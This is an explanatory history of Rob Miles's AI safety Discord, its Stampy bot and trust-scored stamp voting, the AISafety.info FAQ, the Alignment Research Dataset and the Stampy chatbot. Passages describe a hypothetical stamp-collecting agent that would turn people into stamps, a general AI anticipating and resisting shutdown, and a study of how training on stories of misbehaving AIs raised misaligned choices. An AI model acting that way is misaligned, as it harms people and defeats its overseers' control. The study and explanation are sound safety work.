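# Rob Miles's AI safety Discord and the Stampy volunteer community

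## The Discord server and the Stampy bot, 2020 to 2021

Robert Miles makes YouTube videos that explain the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence to a general audience. By the spring of 2021 he had set up a server for his viewers on Discord, a chat platform. There he ran a bot named Stampy, which copied questions from the comments under his videos into the chat and posted the members' answers back to YouTube. Volunteers from the server later built a question-and-answer website, now called AISafety.info, and a chatbot also named Stampy.

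Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and made his first videos as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. Reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first authors to warn about superhuman AI, convinced him to take the subject seriously, according to Soroush Pour, who interviewed him for a podcast in November 2023. By then, his own channel had 145,000 subscribers, and its most popular video had about 600,000 views. He also runs a podcast of summaries from the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly research digest, and has helped research institutes explain their work.

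*AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Spencer Greenberg's interview with Miles on the Clearer Thinking podcast, gives the fullest account of Miles's aims and of the early server. Miles told Greenberg that people tend to cite the most prestigious source they can plausibly claim to have read, so someone who watched a video about a book will mention the book. As a result, he said, videos shape opinion more than anyone would guess from conversation, and serious communicators neglect them. He took no income from YouTube. Supporters on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund covered his work, which left him free to publish slowly and discard half-finished videos that fell short of his standard.

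His subject is AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Miles describes its technical side as the search for a convincing argument that a given system is safe. In his view, nobody could yet make one. He believes that a bad outcome is the default, but he argues that the research is worth doing even without that belief, because AI will have a very large effect on the future and no strong argument shows that the effect will be good.

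The field's central problem is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A weak system with the wrong goal is a nuisance. Greenberg compared the problem to bad steering in a car, which matters little at five miles an hour and a great deal at 150. Miles also distinguished narrow systems from general ones. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, beats any human, but it acts only on the board, so its opponent can lose only a game. If such a program has the wrong goal, its makers can switch it off and adjust it. A general system acts in the same world as its makers and can anticipate their attempt to switch it off. Miles said this argument applies only to systems that behave like agents, choosing their actions to reach a goal. In the worst case, such a system would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, a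 danger the field calls existential risk from AI.

### A place to go after the video

Miles started the server because his channel gave interested viewers no clear next step. He told Clearer Thinking that many enjoyed the videos and would have liked to do more, but instead went on with their lives with a new topic for dinner parties. The comments under the videos didn't meet this need because YouTube threads replies badly and makes it hard to follow a conversation over time.

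When Miles described the server to Greenberg, it was new and had about a hundred members, all Patreon supporters. They discussed AI safety and recommended things to read, and some had split off to start projects together. He wanted to let in more people in stages while keeping the standard of conversation high. Charging for entry is a crude filter because it selects for willingness to pay, but it keeps out casual visitors, and a hundred people are few enough to learn the server's habits from one another.

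He thought he might open the server to everyone before the episode came out on 23 May 2021. The exact date it opened is uncertain, and the change seems to have been gradual. An undated guide for university groups, *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, still told newcomers to message a volunteer known as plex for an invitation. Later posts asked readers to come to the server and introduce themselves. In March 2026, Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory on AISafety.com, *In-person AI safety communities*, still rated the server "very active".

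### The stamp collector

The bot's name comes from a stamp-collecting machine that Miles described in an early guest appearance, Computerphile's 2015 video *Deadly Truth of General AI?*. He used the machine to show why people shouldn't assume that a general artificial intelligence would resemble a human one.

In the thought experiment, a stamp collector builds a machine, connects it to the internet and gives it the single goal of obtaining as many stamps as possible. The machine has an accurate model of the world, which it uses to predict how many stamps would result from each set of messages it could send. It then chooses the option with the highest number. Buying stamps from other collectors scores fairly well, and hijacking the world's printers scores better. Taking apart everything that contains the right chemical elements, including people, and making stamps from it scores higher still.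 The machine has no malice towards people, but its goal gives no weight to anything except stamps.

Stampy is a stamp-collecting bot. Its stamps are emoji reactions, small pictures that Discord users can attach to one another's messages.

### From a YouTube comment to a reply

Miles received far more questions than he had time to answer well. Stampy searched the comments under his videos for questions and posted one to a channel on the server every few hours. Members with different amounts of knowledge would then discuss it and agree on what the answer should include. For example, if a viewer had asked why people could not simply switch off a dangerous AI, one member might point out that this works for a Go program, and another that a general system could foresee the attempt.

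A member then wrote the answer and told Stampy to post it. Before the bot did so, other members had to endorse the draft by attaching a stamp to it. Stampy added up the stamps, which differed in value depending on who gave them. Once the total was high enough, the bot posted the draft on YouTube as a reply to the original comment.

Miles insisted on this step because the replies appeared in what he called a "semi-official" way. Viewers would reasonably assume he endorsed Stampy's answers, so a confident mistake would have been worse for him than no reply.

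The relay was useful to the members as well as the viewers. Miles described the incoming questions as a great source of conversation, and writing for someone who has just seen one video is a fair test of whether the writer understands the subject. The benefit to the wider audience is harder to establish. Miles did not tell Clearer Thinking how many answers Stampy had posted, and nobody appears to have published a count since. A reply under a comment helps the person who asked and those who scroll down far enough to see it, but the next viewer with the same question has to ask again. The volunteers' website later addressed this by keeping answers in one place.

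It is also uncertain whether the relay still runs. The 2026 directory entry lists two uses for the server, discussion of AI safety and work on AISafety.info, and doesn't mention YouTube comments. According to *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the name Stampy now refers to a language-model chatbot on AISafety.info, which writes its own replies when the site has no human-written answer.

### How much a stamp counts

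Members of Miles's server voted on answers with stamps, and the value of a stamp depended on the score of the member who gave it. That score depended on the stamps other people had put on the member's own answers, so members who wrote answers that others thought fit to send gained more say over what to send next.

The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores, but this is harmless as long as the resulting equations have a solution. Greenberg recognised the idea from PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. Miles fixed his own score at 1 by hand. His program wrote all the scores as a system of linear equations and used NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, to solve for everyone at once.

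A small example shows the effect, with illustrative numbers because Miles did not give Greenberg the bot's threshold or exact formula. It assumes that each member's influence is divided among the people whose answers they have stamped, in proportion to the number of stamps, and that trust loses half its value each time it passes from one person to the next. Miles has given three stamps to Ana and one to Ben. Ana has split her stamps equally between Ben and a third member, Cleo, and Ben has split his equally between Ana and Cleo. Cleo has not stamped anything.

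Ana receives three quarters of Miles's influence and half of Ben's, and both amounts are then halved. Ben receives one quarter of Miles's and half of Ana's, halved in the same way. With A for Ana's score and B for Ben's:

A = ½ × (0.75 × 1 + 0.5 × B) = 0.375 + 0.25B

B = ½ × (0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × A) = 0.125 + 0.25A

Substituting the second line into the first gives 0.9375A = 0.40625, so A is about 0.43 and B about 0.23. Cleo, whom Miles has never stamped, still gets ½ × (0.5A + 0.5B), or about 0.17, through two people he trusts.

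If the threshold for posting is 1, a stamp from Miles is enough to send an answer. Ana's and Ben's stamps add up to 0.67, and Cleo's raises the total to only 0.83, so the three of them together cannot send one.

Under these rules, the scores of everyone except Miles can never add up to more than 1, however many people join. Call the total T. The members can receive at most half of Miles's score of 1 plus half of their own total, so T is at most ½ × (1 + T), which means T is at most 1. If trust kept 80 per cent of its value at each step, the limit would be 4. The discount therefore limits the members' total score relative to Miles's, and the threshold determines how much of that total an answer needs. Miles built the bot to save himself time, so a usable version has to let trusted members send answers without him. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would allow Ana and Ben to do so together.

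Without a discount, the equations may have no solution. If Ana and Ben gave all their stamps to each other and trust passed on at full value, then A = 0.75 + B and B = 0.25 + A. Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = A + 1, which no number satisfies.

The assumption that influence is divided in proportion also means that a member's score can fall when someone else receives stamps, which members might not expect. If Miles gives Ben two more stamps, Ana and Ben have three each, and both score 0.33. Ana's score drops from 0.43 even though she has lost no stamps and her answers are no worse.

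### Trust that starts from one person

Miles told Greenberg that he was not sure the fixed score was strictly necessary, but that he "wanted it to be my idea of what's a good response", because the channel was his. The calculation does need some fixed starting point, but it does not have to be a person. Without one, the discount means that the only solution gives everybody a score of zero. PageRank gives every page a small equal share to begin with, and the server could have done the same for its members.

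Because Miles is the only source of trust, fake accounts are worthless. If everyone had been given an equal share instead, anyone could have opened fifty accounts and collected fifty shares. Two newcomers who stamp only each other have scores D = ½E and E = ½D, so both scores are zero, and the same is true of a thousand such accounts. An outsider can gain weight only by writing something that Miles, or somebody his trust has reached, considers worth a stamp. This takes Miles very little work, since a few stamps from him spread through the whole group and members he has never dealt with can gain standing through others.

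But his blind spots spread in the same way. If he preferred breezy answers to careful ones, people who write breezily would gain influence and then reward others like themselves. A well-informed critic of his views on AI could write excellent answers and remain at zero, because the program treats an answer that nobody in the trusted circle likes the same as a bad one. This is defensible for replies under his own videos, because viewers come there for his view of the subject. It would be harder to defend in a reference work presented as representing a whole field.

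Another weakness is that members earn stamps by writing but use them to judge replies, which takes a different skill. Someone may explain the basic arguments well and still approve a technical reply that contains an error. Miles's rule treats writing ability as evidence of good judgement, which is probably sound on average in a group of a hundred people who read each other's work closely. However, a single score cannot show which topics a member judges well.

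### EigenKarma

Other people in the field soon saw a use for the method beyond YouTube comments. Funding for alignment research was growing quickly, and one proposal warned that grantmakers would not have time to examine applicants properly. It suggested that researchers vet each other by passing trust to colleagues whose work they valued. A grantmaker could then look up how much any chosen group trusted an applicant. The proposal suggested the code on Miles's server as a starting point. Some people from the Monastic Academy, a contemplative training centre in Vermont, were already using that code as the basis for a cryptocurrency project.

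Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds websites and tools for people working on AI safety, turned the idea into a working prototype called EigenKarma. The name echoes EigenTrust, an older algorithm for rating participants in file-sharing networks. Unlike Miles's design, the prototype had no common anchor. Each user had a personal network of trust built from their own upvotes, and nobody had a single public score.

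If Ben is the anchor in the example above, with a score of 1, and all the stamps stay the same, Ana scores 0.25 and Cleo 0.31, which reverses their order. Miles scores zero because nobody has ever stamped one of his answers. One person's taste no longer determines the scores for the whole group, and someone who games the system for a million upvotes gains nothing with users who don't trust the voters.

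By February 2023 the volunteers were testing EigenKarma with the prize-competition platform Superlinear Prizes, the research organisation Apart Research and a few other communities. It ran through a Discord bot and a website, and other platforms could connect to it. Critics objected that it weakened privacy, because anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. The developers conceded this and said they could make such snooping harder but not rule it out. Critics also objected that newcomers, whom nobody trusts yet, would have trouble getting anyone to see their work. Newcomers to Miles's server had the same difficulty, but they could at least join the discussion in the channel and earn a first stamp by being helpful. A feed that hides untrusted authors takes away that opportunity.

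The software also needed faster algebra before it could handle large networks, and its lead developer was looking for $75,000 to work on it full-time for a year. The project made little further progress, and someone who had hoped to improve it later described it as "basically abandoned".

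## From a volunteer wiki to AISafety.info, 2021 to 2023

The volunteers on Miles's server began to keep questions and answers on their own site, Stampy's Wiki, so that viewers would not have to ask the same things under each video. They hoped it would grow into an FAQ that covered all of existential risk from AI and gave newcomers a single place to start. In early 2023, a team member said that they had been building towards the platform for three years.

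By January 2022 the wiki was usable but short of writers, so the volunteers advertised for some in a classified thread on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's widely read blog. They wanted people who cared about alignment but had no time or training for research. Applicants needed very little experience, since they could contribute questions even if they knew none of the answers. New writers would get an invitation to the "Patron Discord", so the server was apparently not yet open to everyone. Alexander repeated the appeal among his favourite notices in *Open Thread 209*, which an index of the blog's archive, *Rob Miles*, dates to 31 January 2022.

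The wiki took its name and its stamp jokes from the bot, and some people warned the volunteers that serious readers would dismiss it. By about late 2022 the volunteers had built a more sober version called Alignment.Wiki, which was the same site with a different design. They already expected to move again, and when they advertised paid work in early 2023, the site was called AISafety.info. According to StampyAI's *Stampy UI*, the guide to the site's code, the old address, stampy.ai, remained as a playful version for readers who find existential risk "too serious".

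### Questions from beginners

The volunteers also looked for questions outside YouTube. They ran threads titled *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the writing on alignment appears. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. The threads were meant to be monthly. Nobody had to read anything or search for an answer before posting, because the organisers thought many people kept quiet for fear of looking stupid.

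The threads also supplied material for the site. Anyone who posted had to accept that the volunteers might reuse the text, and the organisers encouraged people to reply with a link to an existing answer and then improve that answer if it fell short. For example, Olivier Coutu, a contributor, told one newcomer that the site had no answer yet to their first question, but suggested its page on prosaic alignment, the idea that methods close to today's might be enough, as a place to start. He added that the team was writing a page about the safety of oracles, AI systems that only answer questions.

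Some questions had no agreed answer to link to. One reader asked why researchers talk about aligning AI with human values and leave out other animals. Another participant replied that the hard part is aligning a system with anybody at all. The discussion then turned to whether success with one person would carry over to eight billion. Miles thought that aligning an AI with one person already involved most of the difficulty, because even one person's wants conflict. His opponent answered that many people would gladly use an obedient AI to harm others, so most of the danger would remain. Writing an FAQ entry on this subject is harder than writing a definition because the writer has to describe a disagreement.

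### A page that grows as it is read

*AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the team's first advertisement for paid writers, argued that FAQs tend to be either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. The team's solution was to keep a large collection but show very little of it at once. The page opens with a few example questions. Clicking on one unfolds its answer and shows related questions below, which the reader can open in turn. The team compared the effect to a "tab explosion in one page", referring to how people reading an online encyclopedia end up with twenty tabs open.

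A reader with a particular question can instead use the search box, which searches by meaning, so the reader doesn't have to guess the site's wording. Software of this kind turns each question into a long list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then does the same with what the reader types and shows the closest matches. Somebody who types "why not just unplug it?" could find an answer about switching off a dangerous AI even though the two share almost no words. In the version advertised in the question threads, the search ran inside the reader's browser.

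If none of the results fit, the reader can click "I'm asking something else" to see draft answers or submit the question as a request. These requests form a list of missing answers to write. The list is biased toward what visitors think to ask, but that is reasonable for an introductory site.

The web address stores which questions are open, so a reader can share a link to one answer or several at once. StampyAI also lets other websites embed the search box and the questions. The team wanted people to be able to send the same link to almost anyone, including sceptics with objections, curious people who wanted to learn more, and readers who were already convinced and wanted to know how to help. For the last group, they also kept reference pages, including an overview of what each organisation in the field was working on and an index of videos.

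### From draft to published answer

The volunteers write each answer in a Google Doc. AISafety.info's draft on its own scope has the text at the top and three headings below it. "Alternative phrasings" is for other ways of asking the question, and "Related" is for the questions that will appear when a reader opens this one. Both are still blank. Under "Scratchpad", an editor has noted a plan for a companion page on who writes and funds the site. Because many people have written hundreds of answers, somebody has to watch for duplicates, and there is also a note that someone called Murphant had spotted an overlap with an existing answer, "What is Stampy's AI Safety Info?".

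AISafety.info described the rest of the usual process in a guide for a writing event in June 2023. An author first picks a question from a list in Coda, an online service that combines documents with databases, or proposes a new one on Discord. The list shows whether anyone has started answering each question. Most answers are a few paragraphs long and link to fuller treatments elsewhere. This kind of writing is called distillation, which means rewriting scattered or technical material as a short, clear explanation.

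The author then opens a Discord thread about the draft and alerts the members who have volunteered to give feedback. After several rounds, once confident in the answer, the author alerts the reviewers, who decide whether it is ready. With the Stampy bot, that decision had depended on a count of stamps. Once an answer is ready, a program copies the text from the Google Doc into Coda, and the website reads it from there.

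Every published answer on the site has an edit button that opens the Google Doc behind it, where anyone can comment or suggest a change. A reader who spots a mistake can point to the exact sentence without joining Discord or learning how the site works. Suggestions do not change the text until an editor accepts them, which protects it from vandalism. However, someone has to read the suggestions, and that work grows with the number of answers and readers.

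Writers could use a language model for the first draft if they disclosed it in a comment and took responsibility for any invented facts. The guide warned them not to do this on subjects they didn't know well enough to catch such errors. The rule is sensible, but it makes the tool less useful to beginners, who most need help with a draft and are least able to check it.

### What the site covers

The draft on scope also contains the clearest statement of the site's editorial policy. The site is mainly about extinction-scale dangers from future AI systems that can outsmart people and act in ways their designers and users did not intend. Several familiar worries are therefore peripheral. A biased hiring program is too small a danger, and a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a weapon is a case of misuse, since the system does what its user wants. The editors acknowledge that many smaller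 risks matter too.

Within that scope, the editors aim to inform readers about the risk of extinction, not to campaign for any particular policy. They try to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and to represent all the major positions where the field disagrees. For the YouTube replies, by contrast, Miles had deliberately based the scoring on his own idea of a good response.

This is a fair standard for a reference work, but it introduces a slant. People who think the danger is imaginary rarely become AI safety researchers, so a faithful summary of the field's opinions will give their view less room than a survey of all AI researchers would. The site includes answers to sceptics' objections, but gives them from the field's point of view. A reader who wants the sceptics' best case in their own words has to follow the links or look elsewhere.

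### Trial work and paid fellowships

Volunteers writing in their spare time could not fill the site quickly, so in early 2023 the team announced the Distillation Fellowship, a paid three-month programme for writers and editors. Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens had offered to fund it. The first cohort had up to five places at $2,500 a month for full-time work, or at most $37,500 in total stipends.

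Applicants joined the Discord server, wrote new answers or improved old ones on the site until 6 March, and then sent in a form listing what they had done. There was no interview or test. The team promised to consider the quality of applicants' writing, their help with running the project, and how useful their feedback had been to other writers, which the team measured partly by the stamps that feedback received. Newcomers could join weekly calls that introduced them to the work, and could write alongside others in a virtual office.

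Trial work is probably a better guide than a CV to how someone will edit an FAQ, and the site kept the answers of applicants who did not get a place. But those applicants worked unpaid, and people with jobs or children had less time for it than students. The team said they would take limited time into account for anyone who told them about it, and that contributions would count towards later rounds.

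One reader asked whether two earlier AI safety writing contests had inspired the fellowship. The team said they had not, and that as far as they knew those contests had no clear outlet for the winning entries. The fellows would write for an existing site, and Miles could send a large audience to it.

For the second cohort, which ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023, the team shortened the trial to a long weekend. They chose the fellows through a write-a-thon, held with Apart Research from 16 to 18 June and open to anyone. The pay was the same, and the team planned for at least five places. Each article had one main author with the final say, but the organisers wanted people to edit one another's work, and the application form asked authors to rank those who had helped them most. People who had not submitted an article could still apply based on the help they had given.

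Two more write-a-thons followed in 2023. Siao (2023), in *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon (Aug 25-28)*, described the August event as a way for people to do something useful without a large commitment or much technical knowledge. Siao borrowed the term "legitimate peripheral participation" from the study of apprenticeship, where it describes how newcomers learn a trade by doing small but real jobs beside experienced people. The third event, announced in *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* (2023), had the same format.

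Each write-a-thon offered $2,200 in prizes, with $1,000 for the best contributor and smaller sums for the next three. In June and August, the organisers gave the remaining $200 to a serious entrant drawn at random, and in October to whoever had been most helpful to others. The random draw gave beginners with no hope of placing in the top four a reason to enter. The October prize rewarded editing, which the team needed and which entrants competing to write the best article would tend to neglect.

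The first fellows reported on their work in April 2023 in *New Distillations on Stampy's AI Safety Info*, which listed answers from the previous month and invited readers to request more on any question about AI safety, however basic or advanced. A second list followed. By the end of the second fellowship, the site had 280 published answers and hundreds of drafts. It is hard to say how much of this the fellows contributed, because the team did not publish a count from before the first cohort started, volunteers kept writing throughout, and the fellows spent part of their time improving existing answers, which did not add to the total.

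In October 2023 the team said it would soon announce a third fellowship, and the organisers of that month's write-a-thon told participants that taking part was the basis for applying to future fellowships. These plans depended on funding and volunteers' time. No published call for applications, list of fellows or report of their work shows that a third cohort started, so it probably did not.

### The soft launch

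On 5 October 2023, three days after the second fellowship ended, the team published *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought the site was ready for readers who knew the subject, and wanted those readers' criticism before Miles sent his YouTube audience to it. They most wanted to hear about factual and logical errors, especially ones that were easy to miss, then missing information, and then passages that were hard to understand. They also offered to arrange calls with experts who could advise on their specialities.

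No one in the comments answered the request to point out subtle errors. The most detailed complaints were about how the site would look to a beginner and how it behaved on the screen. The commenters' silence on subtle errors is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, since finding such an error takes an expert with an hour to spare, while anyone can spot a confusing page within a minute.

One commenter, who was not an expert in AI, started at the top and read the "New to AI Safety" section as if they knew nothing. They read that AI systems were growing more capable, and asked what the systems were capable of. They read that such systems might soon reach superhuman skill, and asked how. They thought a real newcomer would have stopped reading before the text got to human extinction. This was a serious fault in a site that claimed to be for everybody, because the first paragraph a beginner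 would see depended on knowledge that beginners don't have.

The team agreed that the section needed work. They explained that an overview can't be short, cover a lot of ground and leave no gaps in its argument all at once, but they thought this one had room for a little more explanation and a few more links. The expanding design should help, since an introduction can make a claim in one sentence and leave the reasons to the questions underneath. But it only helps readers who are interested enough to click.

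The same commenter disliked the glossary, which put a dotted underline beneath every occurrence of a technical term and showed a definition when the reader hovered over it. A paragraph that used "AGI" several times was full of underlines, so the commenter suggested marking only the first use. The team found this reasonable and promised to pass it on, but pointed out that readers who met the term further down might not realise that an earlier use had a definition attached.

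Another reader thought the content was great but had trouble navigating the site. When they closed a question, they expected the related questions they had opened beneath it to close too, but these stayed open, and the page became more cluttered with each click. They could not tell which question had led to which, and the only ways they found to start again were to click the Stampy logo or delete the end of the web address, which lists the open questions. They also kept seeing questions with no obvious connection to the one they had opened, which discouraged them because they could never feel that they had finished a topic.

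The site avoided showing readers too much at the start, but a curious reader could clutter the page within a few minutes. If each answer brought up three new questions, a reader who opened five would add five answers and fifteen headings to the page, whereas a conventional FAQ stays the same length.

The team admitted that the behaviour was confusing and said they already planned to change it but had not settled the details. They were less sure why unconnected questions appeared. Some might come from the "show more questions" option or be left over from an answer the reader had opened earlier, and others might be genuine links whose relevance was not obvious. They considered any other cause a bug and wanted an example. The reader had suggested colouring questions by type and indenting them further to show which belonged to which. The team passed both ideas to the volunteer developers, who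 were looking for someone to lead a redesign.

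## The research dataset and the chatbot, 2022 to 2026

The website Stampy's AI Safety Info could answer a question only if somebody had already written about it. Its donation page described a plan to cover the "long tail" of uncommon questions with an "automated distiller", which would search the alignment literature and summarise what it found. This became the Stampy chatbot, which draws on the Alignment Research Dataset, a downloadable collection of papers, posts and transcripts that another group had started.

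### Collecting the literature

In 2022, J. H. Kirchner and four colleagues took part in the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams spend a few months on a research project. Alignment researchers often published quickly and informally, on forums and blogs as well as in papers, and newcomers found the field hard to survey. Kirchner's team gathered this writing into a dataset and analysed it in *Understanding AI alignment research*, which the dataset's current maintainers ask users to cite.

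The team began with a bibliography from early 2020 and added papers by hand, either from other reading lists or on their own judgement. They preferred to miss a relevant paper than to include an irrelevant one. In the first results, posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, were increasing fast, but oddly, the number of alignment papers on the preprint server arXiv seemed to be falling.

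The researchers suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find them. A model called SPECTER converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, which the classifier used to distinguish alignment papers from the non-alignment papers they cited. This is harder than distinguishing them from papers on quantum physics, because a paper shares much of its vocabulary with its references. The team then used the classifier to score every paper in arXiv's AI category from 0 to 1. After skimming the results, they added the papers that scored above 0.75, and the apparent decline turned into rapid growth.

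They also used SPECTER's numbers to sort the literature into five groups of similar papers. One group dealt with agents that act in an environment, and another with tools such as language models, which turn an input into an output. The others covered theoretical foundations, governance and human values. The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work, but it had little connection to the applied research, and a few prolific authors wrote much of it. The division is partly a matter of choice, since the user sets the number of groups and the team named them after skimming the papers. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the same five groups to arrange its references on alignment.

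### The volunteers take over

The original dataset stopped in June 2022. That September, in *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a volunteer who had worked on the Stampy website's search described a new project to make the dataset searchable for researchers. Some of the site's software engineers had just formed Alignment Ecosystem Development to do this kind of work full-time. The volunteer got a few prototypes running.

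O'Connell explained in *add loader script*, an early change to the code, that the volunteers could not be sure the inherited papers that the classifier had found were about alignment. They therefore kept the full text only of those that a person had checked and labelled. The loading script skipped entries without text, which in effect removed the unchecked papers. By the time they launched the chatbot, the volunteers were aiming for "quality over quantity".

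They also automated the updates. StampyAI's guide to the code, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, describes a program that goes through each source, skips whatever is already in the database, and saves the text and details of anything new. A separate command prepares new and altered entries for the chatbot. Another script finds forum posts that lack the required topic tags and marks them for removal from the chatbot's index. A maintainer can preview the list first, a sensible precaution because authors and readers don't always tag posts consistently.

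### What the dataset contains

Every entry has an identifier, a source, a title, authors, the full text, a link and a publication date. A forum post can also have tags and karma, a score based on readers' votes, and a paper can have an abstract. The dataset's public description, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 entries. The volunteers have to run a command to update that figure, so it may be out of date, and they do not appear to have published a newer one. Collection probably continued into 2026, because a public feed of alignment writing that includes Stampy's answers was still adding articles in March of that year.

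The sources include research papers, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, company and personal blogs, course readings, and transcripts from YouTube channels, one of them Miles's own. According to an undated file list, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* contains about 440 megabytes of material. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum supply 137 megabytes, or 31 per cent, and arXiv supplies 117. AISafety.info's own answers take up less than one megabyte, or about 0.2 per cent. A chatbot that searched everything evenly would therefore retrieve the volunteers' plain explanations far less often than long forum posts by people who already knew the subject.

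On the dataset's page, the volunteers warn that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk" and that anyone who trains a language model on the collection should take care. The concern is that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems turning against people may learn to behave like those systems.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed most writing about AI from the training text, the figure fell to 31 per cent. They also added artificial documents equal to about 1 per cent of the training text. Documents about AIs that behaved badly raised the figure to 51 per cent, while documents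 about AIs that behaved well cut it to 9 per cent.

The researchers used 529 labelled documents from the Alignment Research Dataset to test the word list they used to filter out writing about AI, and they thanked the AISafety.info team. Their results only partly support the volunteers' caution. The documents about bad behaviour made no difference on a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After the kind of further training that companies use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained on those documents was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

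The Stampy chatbot looks up passages in the dataset instead of training on them, so the gloomy posts are unlikely to change how it behaves. They can still change what it tells people, because when asked about the chance of extinction, it will draw on whoever has written most about the subject.

### AlignmentSearch

In early 2023 a LessWrong user called ArthurB offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could take people through the standard beginner's mistakes about alignment. Several programmers responded. Slides for a planning meeting on 13 April, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), list five prototypes, including one by the Stampy volunteers. Attendees wanted a chatbot that avoided invented facts, cited its sources, kept jargon to a minimum and let readers ask for more detail.

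The most influential of the other entries was AlignmentSearch. Three McGill University students, Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, built it and described it in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*. They split the Alignment Research Dataset into blocks of about 220 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had ChatGPT answer from the blocks closest to the question. Preparing all 1.2 gigabytes of text for the search cost them about $50. They left out LessWrong posts with negative karma and attached the author and title to every block, so that users could ask for a particular researcher's view even if the passage didn't name the researcher.

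The students thought the answers were much better than ChatGPT's own, though they did not measure the difference. One reader found that the program had trouble with basic questions. When asked why people consider AI an existential risk, it answered that a self-improving system might turn humans into paper clips. It cited a source but left out every step of the argument between self-improvement and that outcome. The students agreed that such errors were a problem and expected the full dataset and better prompts to reduce them.

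Soon after the students entered AlignmentSearch in the contest, TheBayesian, who had submitted it, wrote that they planned to contact the Stampy team and perhaps combine their work. The Stampy team built on AlignmentSearch, and a later comment under the students' announcement gave Stampy's address for the latest version.

### From a question to an answer

On 22 December 2023, markov announced a prototype chatbot on the team's behalf in *AI Safety Chatbot* (2023). It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model on its own relies on training data that ends at some past date and may include little about alignment. With retrieval, the volunteers can add an article to the database and the chatbot can use it without retraining.

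Before anyone asks the chatbot a question, a program splits every document into chunks of a fixed size, as AISafety.info explained at the launch. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers like those the website's search box uses to compare meanings, and a database stores the vectors. The chatbot has to find passages that help answer a question their authors may never have considered, whereas the search box only has to find a similar question.

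Suppose a reader asks, "Wouldn't a really intelligent AI know right from wrong?" The program turns the question into a vector and compares it with the stored ones. Stampy's vectors contain 1,536 numbers each, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let the question be (0.8, 0.6, 0). A passage arguing that intelligence does not determine goals might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), one on whether moral facts exist (0.8, 0, 0.6), and one on export controls for computer chips (0, 0.6, 0.8). The program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results:

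Intelligence and goals: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

Moral facts: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64

Export controls: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

If the program takes the best two passages, it picks the ones on goals and on moral facts. It puts them into a prompt with the question and instructions for arranging the answer and formatting the citations. The language model might then write that a system could understand human morality perfectly well and still not care about it, with a link to the essay on goals. It might add that philosophers disagree about whether moral facts would motivate anyone who knew them, with a link to the second source.

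The chatbot has a glossary like the website's, with one-sentence definitions that the volunteers wrote. It explains terms that may appear in an answer, such as "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The prototype also offered three levels of difficulty, which used the same chunks and differed only in the instructions to the language model. The volunteers therefore need only one library, but the model may have to simplify a passage written for specialists when it answers a beginner.

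Below each generated answer, the chatbot suggests follow-up questions that people on the team have answered. Those answers have a darker background to show that a person wrote them. At launch, the language model always generated the first reply. The team later adopted the policy, described in *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, of putting human-written answers first.

### Checking the citations

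The team admits that the Stampy chatbot sometimes makes things up, and advises readers who are in doubt to follow the links. This is an improvement on a chatbot that gives no sources, because readers who suspect a mistake have somewhere to look. However, the process AISafety.info described has no step that compares the finished answer with the source passages, so the language model can attach a genuine link to a sentence that the source does not support.

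Splitting documents into chunks creates another risk. Authors often set out an objection at length before they reply to it. If the objection and the reply fall in different chunks, the search may find only the objection, and the chatbot may then present it as the author's opinion, even though the quotation and link are correct. A search for the nearest passages also returns something even when the library contains nothing useful, so the model has to detect this and avoid answering from those passages.

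Checking also takes effort, because the link leads to a whole paper or post and the reader has to find the relevant part and understand it. An alignment researcher can do this in a few minutes, but someone new to the subject probably can't, and is also less likely to notice a mistake.

Feedback from readers might have shown how often this happened. When the prototype came out, the team logged every conversation but had no way to pick out the complaints. One commenter suggested telling people to type the word "feedback". The developers planned to add buttons for rating answers, which would also have let them compare prompts, but they do not appear to have published any results.

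### The recorded sessions of 2024

The closest thing to an evaluation of the chatbot is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, an internal review from the summer of 2024. The reviewer watched the available screen recordings of people using the chatbot between early June and the beginning of August. Many visits were very short and involved only a little scrolling. Some people clicked on a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer went on to another question, and those who did almost always chose another suggestion. The reviewer took this as a sign of casual interest.

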